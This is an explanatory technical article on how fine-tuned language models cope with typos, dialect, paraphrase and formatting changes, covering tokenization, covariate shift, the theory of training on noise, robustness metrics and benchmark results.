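# Robustness of fine-tuned language models to varied input, and whether training on realistic noise improves it

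## What input variability and robustness mean for a fine-tuned model

A language model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when the input differs from the kind of text it was trained and tested on. Users misspell or omit words, paste in odd formatting, and write in dialects or a second language. Developers usually adapt a general model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Because that dataset is mostly clean, a common proposal is to add controlled errors to it, on the assumption that they approximate the variability of real input.

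Take a request for a translation, followed by a sentence in German. A user might write it in any of these ways:

- clean: "Translate this from German to English"
- with typos: "Tranzlate dhiss from German to English"
- with words missing: "Translate German English"
- in second-language English: "Make this text in English from German"
- in another format: "change lang German -> English"

All but the version with missing words follow templates from *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025), which were meant to imitate learners of English and hurried users. Given the typos, the second-language phrasing or the arrow, a robust model should translate as well as it does for the clean request. The version with missing words leaves out "from" and "to", which gave the direction of the translation. The German sentence underneath makes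 the direction clear again, so the model should still translate into English. Without that sentence, the request would have two readings, and the model should ask which one the user meant. Robustness here means responding correctly to what the input still specifies, even if that response differs from the one to the clean request.

When a model takes actions as well as answering questions, the standard applies to both. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants but kept the information sought, the names, the numbers and the expected outcome the same. They counted an assistant as reliable only if it returned the same answer or carried out the same actions. Indirect and formal requests mostly led their agents to leave out required steps, which a fluent reply can hide.

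### How a typo reaches the model

Developers train a base model on a very large body of text, typically to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Fine-tuning then adjusts the resulting parameters using examples of the target task. In instruction tuning, which is used for most chat assistants, the examples are instructions paired with good responses.

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts each input into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with an integer. The integer identifies a row in the embedding table, which is a table of vectors, and the network computes only with those vectors. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary mostly from how often strings occur, so common words tend to get their own token, while rarer strings are split into several tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tokenizer that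 learned from web pages full of the typo "teh" may well hold it as a single token, while one that learned from edited prose probably will not.

A single keystroke can therefore change the tokens a model receives. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the misspelling "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". The model receives two vectors, neither of them the vector for "young", and must recover the word from its surroundings, which it can often do. Tsuji and colleagues collected dictionary definitions from which each model could name the defined word, then inserted one stray character into the most important token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 and to 95% for the largest. Tokenizers also split correctly spelled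 words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) cites "Ostriches", which one tokenizer cuts into four pieces, and reports generally better results on inputs in which no word is split.

Deleting a word, unlike misspelling one, removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing characters at random disturbs the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting words at the same rate. Part of that gap arises because the rate applies to each character in one case and each word in the other. At a rate of 10%, a five-letter word has a 10% chance of being deleted but a 41% chance of having at least one letter replaced. Tao and colleagues also caution that token disturbance does not fully explain the effect on the model, because removing a content word shifts the model's internal representation more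 than respelling one does, even when the token disturbance is equal. A deletion can remove information, whereas a typo mainly changes how the word is encoded.

### Kinds of variability, and three places to put noise

| Kind of variability | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Character errors | "youneg" for "young" | Spelling, and through it the tokens |
| Word-level changes | A missing "from"; "their" for "there" | Which words appear |
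| Paraphrase and formatting | A hint in place of a command; doubled spaces | Wording or layout |
| Dialect and second-language writing | Omitted articles; other patterns of agreement | Grammar and vocabulary, in regular patterns |
| New topics or sources | Product reviews after training on Wikipedia | Subject, style and method of collection |

Programs can imitate much of the variation in this table. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 edits in eleven families, from swapped letters to reordered data fields. Dialect is harder to treat as noise because it has rules, and random corruption of standard text would reproduce its features only by accident. Chen and colleagues made one set of learner-like errors that belongs to no speech community, and a separate set by applying documented features of Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English.

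New topics and sources, unlike everything above them in the table, are not produced by editing existing test items. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides them into new genres, such as academic papers as against online reviews, and new sub-populations, such as the customers of a different kind of business. Because a question from a new source has no original version to compare it with, as a misspelled question does, a lower score may reflect harder questions as much as a fragile model.

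The word "noise" also covers three changes to training. Input noise alters the text the model receives but keeps the correct answer. Label noise makes the answer wrong and leaves the text unchanged. Embedding noise adds random or adversarially chosen numbers to the token vectors, with the text and answer unchanged.

Input noise can do much less harm than label noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the two on the same tasks. A small Qwen2 model judged the sentiment of reviews with 94.4% accuracy after clean fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 94.2% after fine-tuning with typos at the 40% noise level, but 57.7% after fine-tuning with 40% of the labels flipped. Embedding noise shifts each vector slightly, while a typo replaces the vector with others from elsewhere in the table, often more of them, so success with embedding noise is weak evidence about typos.

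### Covariate shift

Write *x* for an input and *y* for its right answer. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur, and p(y | x) describes the right answer to each. Under covariate shift (statisticians call inputs "covariates"), p(x) differs between training and use while p(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the labels mean the same thing. Typos in a translation request are another example, since they change the input but not the correct translation.

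Other shifts change the correct answer for a given input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint when said of software but praise when said of mascara. The review calls this label shift, whereas *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a change in p(y | x) concept shift and uses "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs. Text from a new source can change both the inputs and the correct answers, and training that varies only the inputs cannot teach a model the changed answers.

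For a fine-tuned model, the shift can be measured against either the fine-tuning data or the base model's pretraining data. A misspelled request may be very different from the fine-tuning examples but similar to web text the base model was trained on. So even if the fine-tuning data has no typos, the model may have been trained on them earlier.

A classical remedy for covariate shift weights each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training, so that inputs that are rare in training but common in use count for more. Weighting cannot supply inputs that the training set lacks altogether. Noise training is appealing because it creates such inputs by altering existing examples, but the original answer must still be correct for the altered input.

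Altered prompts fail to keep their original meaning more often than one might expect. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people compare altered prompts with the originals. They made the typos with the generator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), which follows real keyboard layouts. Both the meaning and the key information survived in 88.3%, 76.7% and 63.3% of prompts at generator settings of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. For rule-based imitations of second-language English, the figure ranged from 60.0% to 73.3%, depending on which first language the rules imitated. Tran used a language model as judge and found that formatting edits always preserved meaning, while word-level edits did so in 74% of cases.

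In a test, such failures make the model look more fragile than it is, because some of its "errors" are on questions that nobody could answer as written. They are worse in training. If an edit removes the fact the answer depends on and the trainer keeps the answer, the pair teaches the model to give a response that the input doesn't support. Heavy input noise can therefore become label noise, which did the most damage in the comparison above.

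### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is the score on clean inputs minus the score on altered ones. The relative drop divides that difference by the clean score to give the share of the original performance that the model loses. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that falls from 40% to 36% loses fewer points than one that falls from 80% to 75%, but it loses a larger share of its original performance (10% versus 6.25%).

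Neither measure allows for the fact that models with better clean scores usually do better on shifted data as well. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from the standard accuracy, based on a trend fitted to models without any special treatment for robustness. A model on this trend has ρ = 0, however much its accuracy drops on the shifted test.

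Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The table adds two invented trends to show the effect of β.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Relative drop | 6.25% | 15.6% |
| ρ if β(80) = 70 and β(90) = 80 | +5 points | −4 points |
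| ρ if β(80) = 74 and β(90) = 74.5 | +1 point | +1.5 points |

B is the better choice if only the shifted data matters, because it gets one more answer in a hundred right there. A is more robust by either measure of the drop. Their order by effective robustness depends on the slope of the trend. B ranks higher only if ten extra points of standard accuracy normally bring less than one extra point on the shifted test. Better models usually gain substantially on shifted data, and in that case A ranks higher.

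Evaluating an intervention such as noise training also requires comparing the model with the same model without the intervention. Suppose a model scores 80% on clean inputs and 70% on noisy ones, and after noise training it scores 70% and 68%. The drop has shrunk from ten points to two, but users with noisy input get fewer right answers than before. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy "relative robustness", which is distinct from the relative drop, and they say a useful intervention should improve both relative robustness and ρ.

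Averages can also hide instability. When Tran swapped easily confused words in a set of science questions, each model's net accuracy hardly changed, but around fifty of its answers did, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Counting only the questions that a model first got right exaggerates the loss, because those answers can only get worse. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger losses for dialect on those questions than on all questions, and part of that difference comes from how the questions were selected.

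### What the proposal has to show

The case for training on realistic noise depends on three separate claims: that synthetic noise resembles the variability of real input, that training on it helps a model handle the errors people make, and that the benefit extends to data from new sources.

To test whether generated noise resembles human error, one has to collect errors that people made and compare their types, rates, positions and combinations with the noise program's output. This test doesn't require running a language model. Basing the noise on a plausible mechanism, such as keyboard layout, is a start but doesn't establish the resemblance. Liu et al. and Chen et al. both state that their variants are controlled stress tests and do not represent how any group of people writes.

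Testing whether training on noise improves robustness to real errors requires fine-tuning the same base model on the same examples, with and without added noise, and comparing the results on natural errors and on clean text. A test set made by the program that corrupted the training set is not enough, because the model may have learned that program's error patterns. Whether the training helps depends only partly on how closely the noise resembles real errors. Crude noise might still push a model to rely more on context, and perfectly realistic noise would add nothing for a model that already handles real errors well.

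Transfer to new sources is the most demanding kind of robustness to show. The test data must come from a different source, with different topics, writers and collection methods, and the model's gain must exceed what its improvement on ordinary test data would predict. Effective robustness measures this excess. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, described the link between robustness to synthetic changes and robustness to natural ones as relatively underexplored for text. A program that adds typos does not change the topic, the facts or the style of the answers. If training on its output improves performance on new sources, the improvement must come from a more general change in how the model handles text, including text without typos.

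## Theory: why training on noise could help, and when it should not

Training on noise may produce such a general change through regularization, which discourages a model from fitting accidental features of its training examples. The claim that input noise has this effect dates from the 1990s, and researchers still cite it as a reason to fine-tune language models on noisy text. A simpler explanation is coverage, meaning that a model handles typos better because its training data included them. The two explanations imply different results on clean text and on unfamiliar errors.

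### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed networks whose inputs are lists of numbers. Take a model *f* with a single numerical output, an input *x* and a target *t*. During training, add to *x* a random vector ξ whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Gaussian noise is the usual choice. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the new output:

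f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Subtract the target, square the result, and drop everything beyond second order in ξ:

(f(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (f − t)² + 2(f − t) Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + (Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f − t) Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now average over the noise. The second term vanishes because ξᵢ averages to zero. In the last two terms, ξᵢξⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise, which leaves

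(f − t)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f − t)∇²f

Here ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input, and ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives, a measure of curvature.

The curvature term can be negative, so it is not yet a sensible penalty. But averaging over the targets that occur with a given *x* turns f − t into f(x) − E[t | x], the gap between the model's output and the average target. Without noise, the best possible model has no gap. With noise, the best model has a gap of order σ², so the curvature term is of order σ⁴ and negligible. Near the optimum, then:

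noisy loss ≈ clean loss + σ² · E‖∇f(x)‖²

The added term penalizes a model whose output changes quickly when its input changes slightly. With σ = 0.1, a slope of 3 adds 0.09 to the loss and a slope of 1 adds 0.01. A model that bends sharply to pass through every training point has steep slopes, so it is penalized most. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the slopes are the weights and the penalty is exactly σ²‖w‖², as in ridge regression.

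Training a language model minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Bishop repeated the derivation for cross-entropy with yes-or-no targets and again obtained a penalty on squared slopes, this time divided by *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the predicted probability. The penalty is proportional to *f*(1 − *f*)‖∇*a*‖², where *a* is the score that the logistic function converts into *f*. For a given slope of *a*, the penalty is therefore largest on inputs where the model is undecided.

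The derivation assumes small noise, a large data set, and a model flexible enough to match the average target. Assuming a large data set is slightly awkward, since overfitting is mainly a problem with small ones.

### Why the derivation does not carry over to text

The Taylor expansion does not apply to typos because they are discrete changes, with no input halfway between "young" and "youneg". They are not small changes either, since Tao and colleagues found that a single changed character alters about three tokens (2.7 to 3.7, depending on the tokenizer). Nor does the noise average out, because a missing letter in one copy of a sentence does not cancel an extra letter in another.

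Bishop's argument fits word edits badly, but it fits noise added to the embedding vectors, as in NEFTune, much better, provided the noise is small. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, give Bishop's result as their theoretical motivation, but their edits include deleting a quarter of an instruction's words or replacing a quarter with another model's guesses. Bishop's result may still help in deciding what to look for in such an experiment, but it can't be used to predict the outcome.

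Text has its own version of the argument. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, considered a model that predicts each word from the one before it. With probability γ, replace the preceding word with a word drawn at random according to how common it is, and keep the word to be predicted. Training on the altered text then gives, on average,

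p_γ(next | previous) = (1 − γ) · p(next | previous) + γ · p(next)

This is interpolation smoothing, an old technique for estimating the probability of word sequences too rare to count reliably. If "Dumpty" follows "Humpty" 99% of the time and is otherwise very rare, noising with γ = 0.2 lowers its estimated probability after "Humpty" to about 79% and gives the rest to words that are common everywhere. This makes the estimate worse for a fixed pair like this one, so Xie and colleagues also designed noise that mostly leaves such pairs alone. Smoothing improves the estimates for most rare sequences because their raw counts are unreliable.

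In their experiments, the noise helped on clean text. On a corpus of 929,000 training words, replacing context words with blanks lowered the test perplexity of a mid-sized network from 80.4 to 78.8, and the more selective noise lowered it to 76.9. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. These were small recurrent networks trained from scratch on little data. A fine-tuned model starts from parameters fitted to a vast amount of text, so it should need less smoothing, although it can still overfit a small fine-tuning set. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) connects this kind of noise to Bishop's by showing that it leads to a data-dependent penalty on squared weights.

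A more general formula needs neither small noise nor derivatives. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, study models in which training changes only the last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a fixed list of features φ, and the output is θ·φ, with θ the trained weights. Let x̃ be a randomly altered copy of *x*, with the answer *y* unchanged. The average squared error over the copies is then exactly

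E[(y − θ·φ(x̃))²] = (y − θ·μ(x))² + θᵀΛ(x)θ

where μ(x) is the average of the copies' features and Λ(x) is their covariance, which records how much the features vary from copy to copy. The last term is a penalty on relying on features that the noise disturbs. It replaces Bishop's even-handed penalty with one shaped by the type of noise. The first term shows a side effect that Bishop's zero-mean noise avoids to first order: the model now fits its answers to the average altered input, which for typos is not the clean input. Fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers too, so for language models the formula is only a guide.

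### Coverage: how close the generator has to come

*Vicinal Risk Minimization* (Chapelle, Weston and colleagues) describes training on altered copies as replacing each training example with a cloud of nearby ones. The paper names two factors that decide whether this works: how well the clouds match the real distribution of inputs, and how large the class of functions is from which training selects the model. A very flexible class can do well if the clouds are accurate, and a restricted class can do well even if they are poor. Gaussian clouds with a linear model give ridge regression again, so the framework covers both accounts. Large language models are very flexible, so their results depend more on how well the clouds match real inputs.

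To measure the match, let q(x̃ | x) be the probability that the noise program turns the clean input *x* into x̃, and r(x̃ | x) the probability that a real user writes x̃ when *x* is meant. Let the loss lie between 0 and B, and let the right answer stay the same under every edit. The risk of a model, R, is its average loss. The total variation distance between *q* and *r* for a given input is

TV(q, r) = ½ Σ |q(x̃ | x) − r(x̃ | x)|

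with the sum running over all possible altered versions. It equals the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving that share can change the average loss by at most B per unit moved, so for any model

|R_r − R_q| ≤ B · E[TV(q, r)]

where the average E runs over clean inputs. If training makes the loss on generated noise small and the average distance is also small, the loss on real noise must be small too.

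Suppose every input contains one error. Among real users, two thirds of the errors are keyboard slips and one third are wrong words, such as "their" for "there". The generator makes 99% keyboard slips and 1% wrong words, and within each kind its errors match the real ones perfectly. The distance is then ½(|0.667 − 0.99| + |0.333 − 0.01|), or about 0.32. Counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0 makes B = 1, so the model's error rates on generated and real noise can differ by up to 32 percentage points. Whether they do depends on how the model handles wrong words:

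| Error rate on keyboard slips | Error rate on wrong words | Error rate on generated noise | Error rate on real noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 40% | 10.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10.9% | 40% |

A test on generated noise barely distinguishes these three models, and it also overstates progress. In this example, which uses invented numbers, further training halves the second model's error rate on keyboard slips but doesn't change its error rate on wrong words. Its error rate on generated noise then falls from 10.3% to 5.4%, but its error rate on real noise falls only from 20% to 16.7%.

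The distance also depends on how often errors occur. If one in ten real requests contains an error and the program alters every request, the distance is at least 0.9, however realistic the errors are. Mixing in unaltered examples reduces the distance.

The inequality follows the same reasoning as a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) about models trained on one source of data and used on another. Their version measures distance on a scale twice as large and adds a term for cases in which the right answer differs between the sources. They also explain that such bounds are often too pessimistic, because total variation treats every distinct string as different. A generator that writes "youneg" therefore counts as no closer to a user who writes "yuong", even if the model handles both in the same way. Total variation also cannot,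 in general, be estimated accurately from samples. Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a distance that counts only differences on which two models of the chosen class could disagree. This distance can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, roughly by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The worse the classifier does, the closer the sources are. A large distance removes the guarantee but does not prove that training on generated noise will fail.

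### Where the predictions differ

If noise works mainly as a regularizer, its exact type should matter little, and training on it should help broadly, including on clean test data, with the largest gains when training examples are few. If it works through coverage, the gains should appear on errors like those in training, shrink as the errors become less similar, and not appear on clean text.

The gains that Xie and colleagues found on clean text look like regularization. The results of *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) fit the coverage account. Random character edits in training helped with real misspellings but made no significant difference on Reddit posts, which differ from standard text mainly in vocabulary and style.

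Tao and colleagues found both patterns in one paper. They trained a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison, adding character noise to half of its training pairs. At a 10% noise rate, the model kept 59% of its clean performance, up from 52%, but the training helped only with character noise. For large language models, they measured how far noise shifts the model's probabilities for the next token, where zero means no shift. Training on either character noise or word noise cut the average shift under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Coverage in its strict form cannot explain why word noise helped. But the baseline appears to be the original models without further training, so the extra training itself may account for some of the shared gain. A smaller shift also does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

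The formula from Morisset and colleagues suggests how training on one kind of noise could help with some other kinds of varied input but not all. Training on noise reduces the model's reliance on the features that the noise disturbs, so it helps with another kind of error to the extent that the error disturbs the same features. Dropped words and typos both make individual words unreliable and could both push a model to rely more on the surrounding context, whereas an unfamiliar topic does neither.

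### When noise should hurt

Training on noise most clearly should not help when the noise changes the right answer, because this amounts to label noise. If deletions turn both "Translate from German" and "Translate to German" into "Translate German", and each keeps its original response, the best the model can do is give each response half the probability. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) warns that reusing full-confidence labels on altered inputs can lower both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The paper proposes learning a confidence for each label from the distance between the altered input and the original.

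Too high a noise rate in training increases error on clean inputs, even when every target stays correct. Consider a linear model f(x) = wx, inputs with variance 1, and targets equal to the inputs, so that the correct weight is 1. With unlimited data, training on inputs with added noise of variance σ² minimizes (w − 1)² + σ²w², which gives w = 1/(1 + σ²). For σ² = 0.25, the weight is 0.8 and the squared error on clean inputs is 0.04. For σ² = 1, the weight is 0.5 and the clean error is 0.25. This smaller weight is the right choice for inputs that are that noisy, where it halves the error from 1 to 0.5, but it makes predictions worse for users with clean inputs.

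Misspelled text partly avoids this problem, because a misspelling is usually recognizable as an error. A large enough model can learn to rely less on "youneg" while still relying on "young". A wrong but correctly spelled word gives no such signal, so training on many of them should make the model rely less on correct words too.

In theory, more noise does not always do more harm. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, split the effect of augmentation in linear models into lower variance (less dependence on which examples happened to be in the training set) and changed bias (systematic error). They found that the net effect is often good in classification but frequently bad in regression with more parameters than examples. Morisset and colleagues found cases in which variance fell substantially while bias did not rise steadily with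 the amount of noise. In images, *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) reports that stronger Gaussian noise over the whole picture hurt accuracy or robustness, while stronger noise confined to a patch improved both. In general, though, moving further from the original data is a risk. *WeMix* (2020) proves that training on altered inputs can give a worse model than training on the originals if the two distributions differ enough, even when the labels are preserved.

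A model can also be too small to fit clean and noisy inputs together. Ben-David and colleagues define λ as the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves on both kinds of input. If λ is large, good results on one kind are weak evidence of good results on the other. This explanation is less convincing for large networks, which can fit even randomly labelled data, as Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Capacity may become a limit again when fine-tuning updates only a small fraction of the parameters.

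Raghunathan and colleagues also show that clean accuracy can fall when none of these conditions holds. Their example is a linear model with three weights, one per feature, and fewer training examples than weights. Many settings of the weights fit the data, and training picks the smallest. Suppose the true weights are (4, 0, 1). From a single clean example, (0, 0, 1), the model learns the weights (0, 0, 1). If the example (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct answer, 4, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (2, 2, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correctly zero, is wrong. If the second feature has a variance of 10 in ordinary data and the first has a variance of 1, the expected squared error on clean inputs rises from 16 to 44. The model could have represented the true weights, but two correct examples were too few to determine them.

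More data should therefore reduce the loss of accuracy on clean inputs, and in their image experiments it did. They also prove that, in linear regression without label noise, this loss can be avoided entirely by using unlabelled clean inputs to keep the new model's predictions close to those of the model trained without alterations. The causes of observed losses are harder to identify. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with character noise, it sorted clean news stories by topic with 72% accuracy, compared with 76% after clean fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the sentiment of clean film reviews was 91% either way. The noise level, model and method were the same for both tasks, so whether training on noise lowers clean accuracy also depends on the task.

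## Benchmarks of models that had no noise training

Noise training can reduce accuracy on clean input, so it is worth doing only if models trained without it get substantially more answers wrong when the input is noisy. Researchers tried it early in machine translation, where noise used to cause very large drops in accuracy. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) tested whether it still did.

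They took a standard set of test sentences and put typing errors into 10% to 100% of the words: two letters swapped, one dropped, one doubled, or one replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. From the scores at each error rate they calculated a slope, which is the number of COMET points a system would lose if every word contained an error. These are their results for English to German:

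| System | Clean COMET score | Slope for swapped letters | Estimated quality lost on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (74 million parameters, one language pair) | 84.61 | −73.61 | 6.54 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters, 202 languages) | 87.82 | −22.45 | 2.73 |
| Tower (7 billion parameters, instruction-tuned) | 88.21 | −19.42 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | 1.15 |

OPUS is an older kind of system, a small network trained from scratch on one pair of languages. With a swap in every word, its translations become nearly worthless, while GPT-3.5 loses about four points. Scores on clean text were of little use in predicting this difference. For English to French, the two systems are only one point apart on clean text, but OPUS has a slope of −71.02 and GPT-3.5 has a slope of −4.46. None of the open systems used a technique designed to make it robust. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training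 data, so the data may have included deliberate noise. The same is true of the other commercial models discussed below.

The last column of the table covers errors that people made, taken from a collection of tweets with hand-corrected versions. About 7% of the English words needed correction. Peters and Martins translated both versions and estimated how much worse the translation of the uncorrected tweet was. The systems rank in the same order as for swapped letters, but the differences between them are much smaller. On Reddit posts, GPT-3.5 beat OPUS by 3.8 points for English to French, compared with 1.1 points on clean sentences. Only about 2% of the English words in those posts are misspelled, so much of the extra gap probably comes from slang, topic and style.

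A developer can also correct the input instead of changing the model. Peters and Martins tried this with a spelling corrector built on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. It raised OPUS's scores by more than 40 points when at least half the words contained errors, helped NLLB and Tower less, and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's scores. On clean text, it lowered scores by at most 0.11 points. On the Reddit posts, it lowered every system's score by more than a point, and it made 34.5% of Tower's translations worse and 29.2% better. Peters and Martins suggest that the posts contain too few errors for the corrections to outweigh the mistakes the corrector introduces. Noise training has the same problem where misspellings are rare.

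### Stronger models and other tasks

GPT-3.5 is itself an old model by now, and translation is only one task. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They altered the questions in four ways:

- word-level edits: typos, missing function words, split or merged words, extra spaces
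- padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- augmentation: an added persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrase: new vocabulary or sentence structure, written by the language model GPT-4o

The table shows how many percentage points a model lost under the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
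|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level edits hurt every model, including the commercial ones. But a table of worst cases exaggerates the typical loss, particularly for word-level edits, where the worst case is the largest of six losses. Averaged over all six edits, the loss is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Claude lost the most to runs of extra spaces and lost 4.28 points to typos. GPT-5 lost the most to typos. The difference between the two models is also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst word-level loss was 4.22 to 10.12 points for Claude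 and 4.08 to 17.22 for GPT-5. These figures may not apply to the stronger models both companies have since released.

Paraphrasing lowered the score of every model except GPT-5 by about a point or less. This is weak evidence about how models handle rewording by people, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions plainer. GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every edit except padding. One of those edits only put spaces around punctuation marks, and it lowered Claude's score by 0.19 points. The severity of the edits does not explain why GPT-5's losses were so uniform.

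This test also had far more typos than ordinary writing. At the default setting, the program alters about half the words in a question, whereas 2% of words on Reddit are misspelled and 7% of words in tweets need correction. If losses were proportional to the number of errors, Claude's loss of 4.28 points would shrink to about 0.6 at the rate in the tweets. This estimate is rough, because Romanou and colleagues tested two open models at different typo rates and found that the losses were not strictly proportional.

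Such dense errors could have made some questions unanswerable, so Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 2,400 altered questions with their originals, covering the four edits most likely to change the meaning. It found that only five had lost information needed for the answer. On a smaller sample, its judgments matched those of three experts 94% of the time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a much smaller share of prompts, 63% to 77%, kept their meaning under heavy typos, but the two tests used different typo generators and criteria. The Brittlebench judges had to decide only whether the same answer still followed, and its typo program did not change equations.

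In a separate analysis of typos, missing function words and extra spaces, step-by-step reasoning before answering reduced Claude's average loss only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. That analysis excluded responses from which the program could not extract an answer, so its losses are not directly comparable with those in the table.

Losses can be much larger when the model has to write something. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models had copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and a program with a space inside a name doesn't run. These results are therefore better evidence about corrupted code than about typos in ordinary requests. On school mathematics problems, the same group of edits lowered Qwen's score by 14.88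 points and Llama's by 3.22.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of the prompt and how much from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the share of the variants of question *i* that the model answers correctly. The total variance then splits into two parts:

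Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large when the same question comes out right in one version and wrong in another. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total. Four invented models illustrate the measure:

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Var(pᵢ) | Average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
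| Always right on 75% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0% |
| Always right on half the questions, right on half the variants of the rest | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 67% |
| Always right on 98% of questions, right on half the variants of the rest | 99% | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 51% |
| Guesses among four options every time | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 100% |

The first two models have the same accuracy, but only the second model's answers depend on the wording, and the measure should detect this difference. The third shows that a high share doesn't necessarily mean many unstable answers. The fourth model's answers are unstable because it lacks the relevant knowledge and may guess differently each time.

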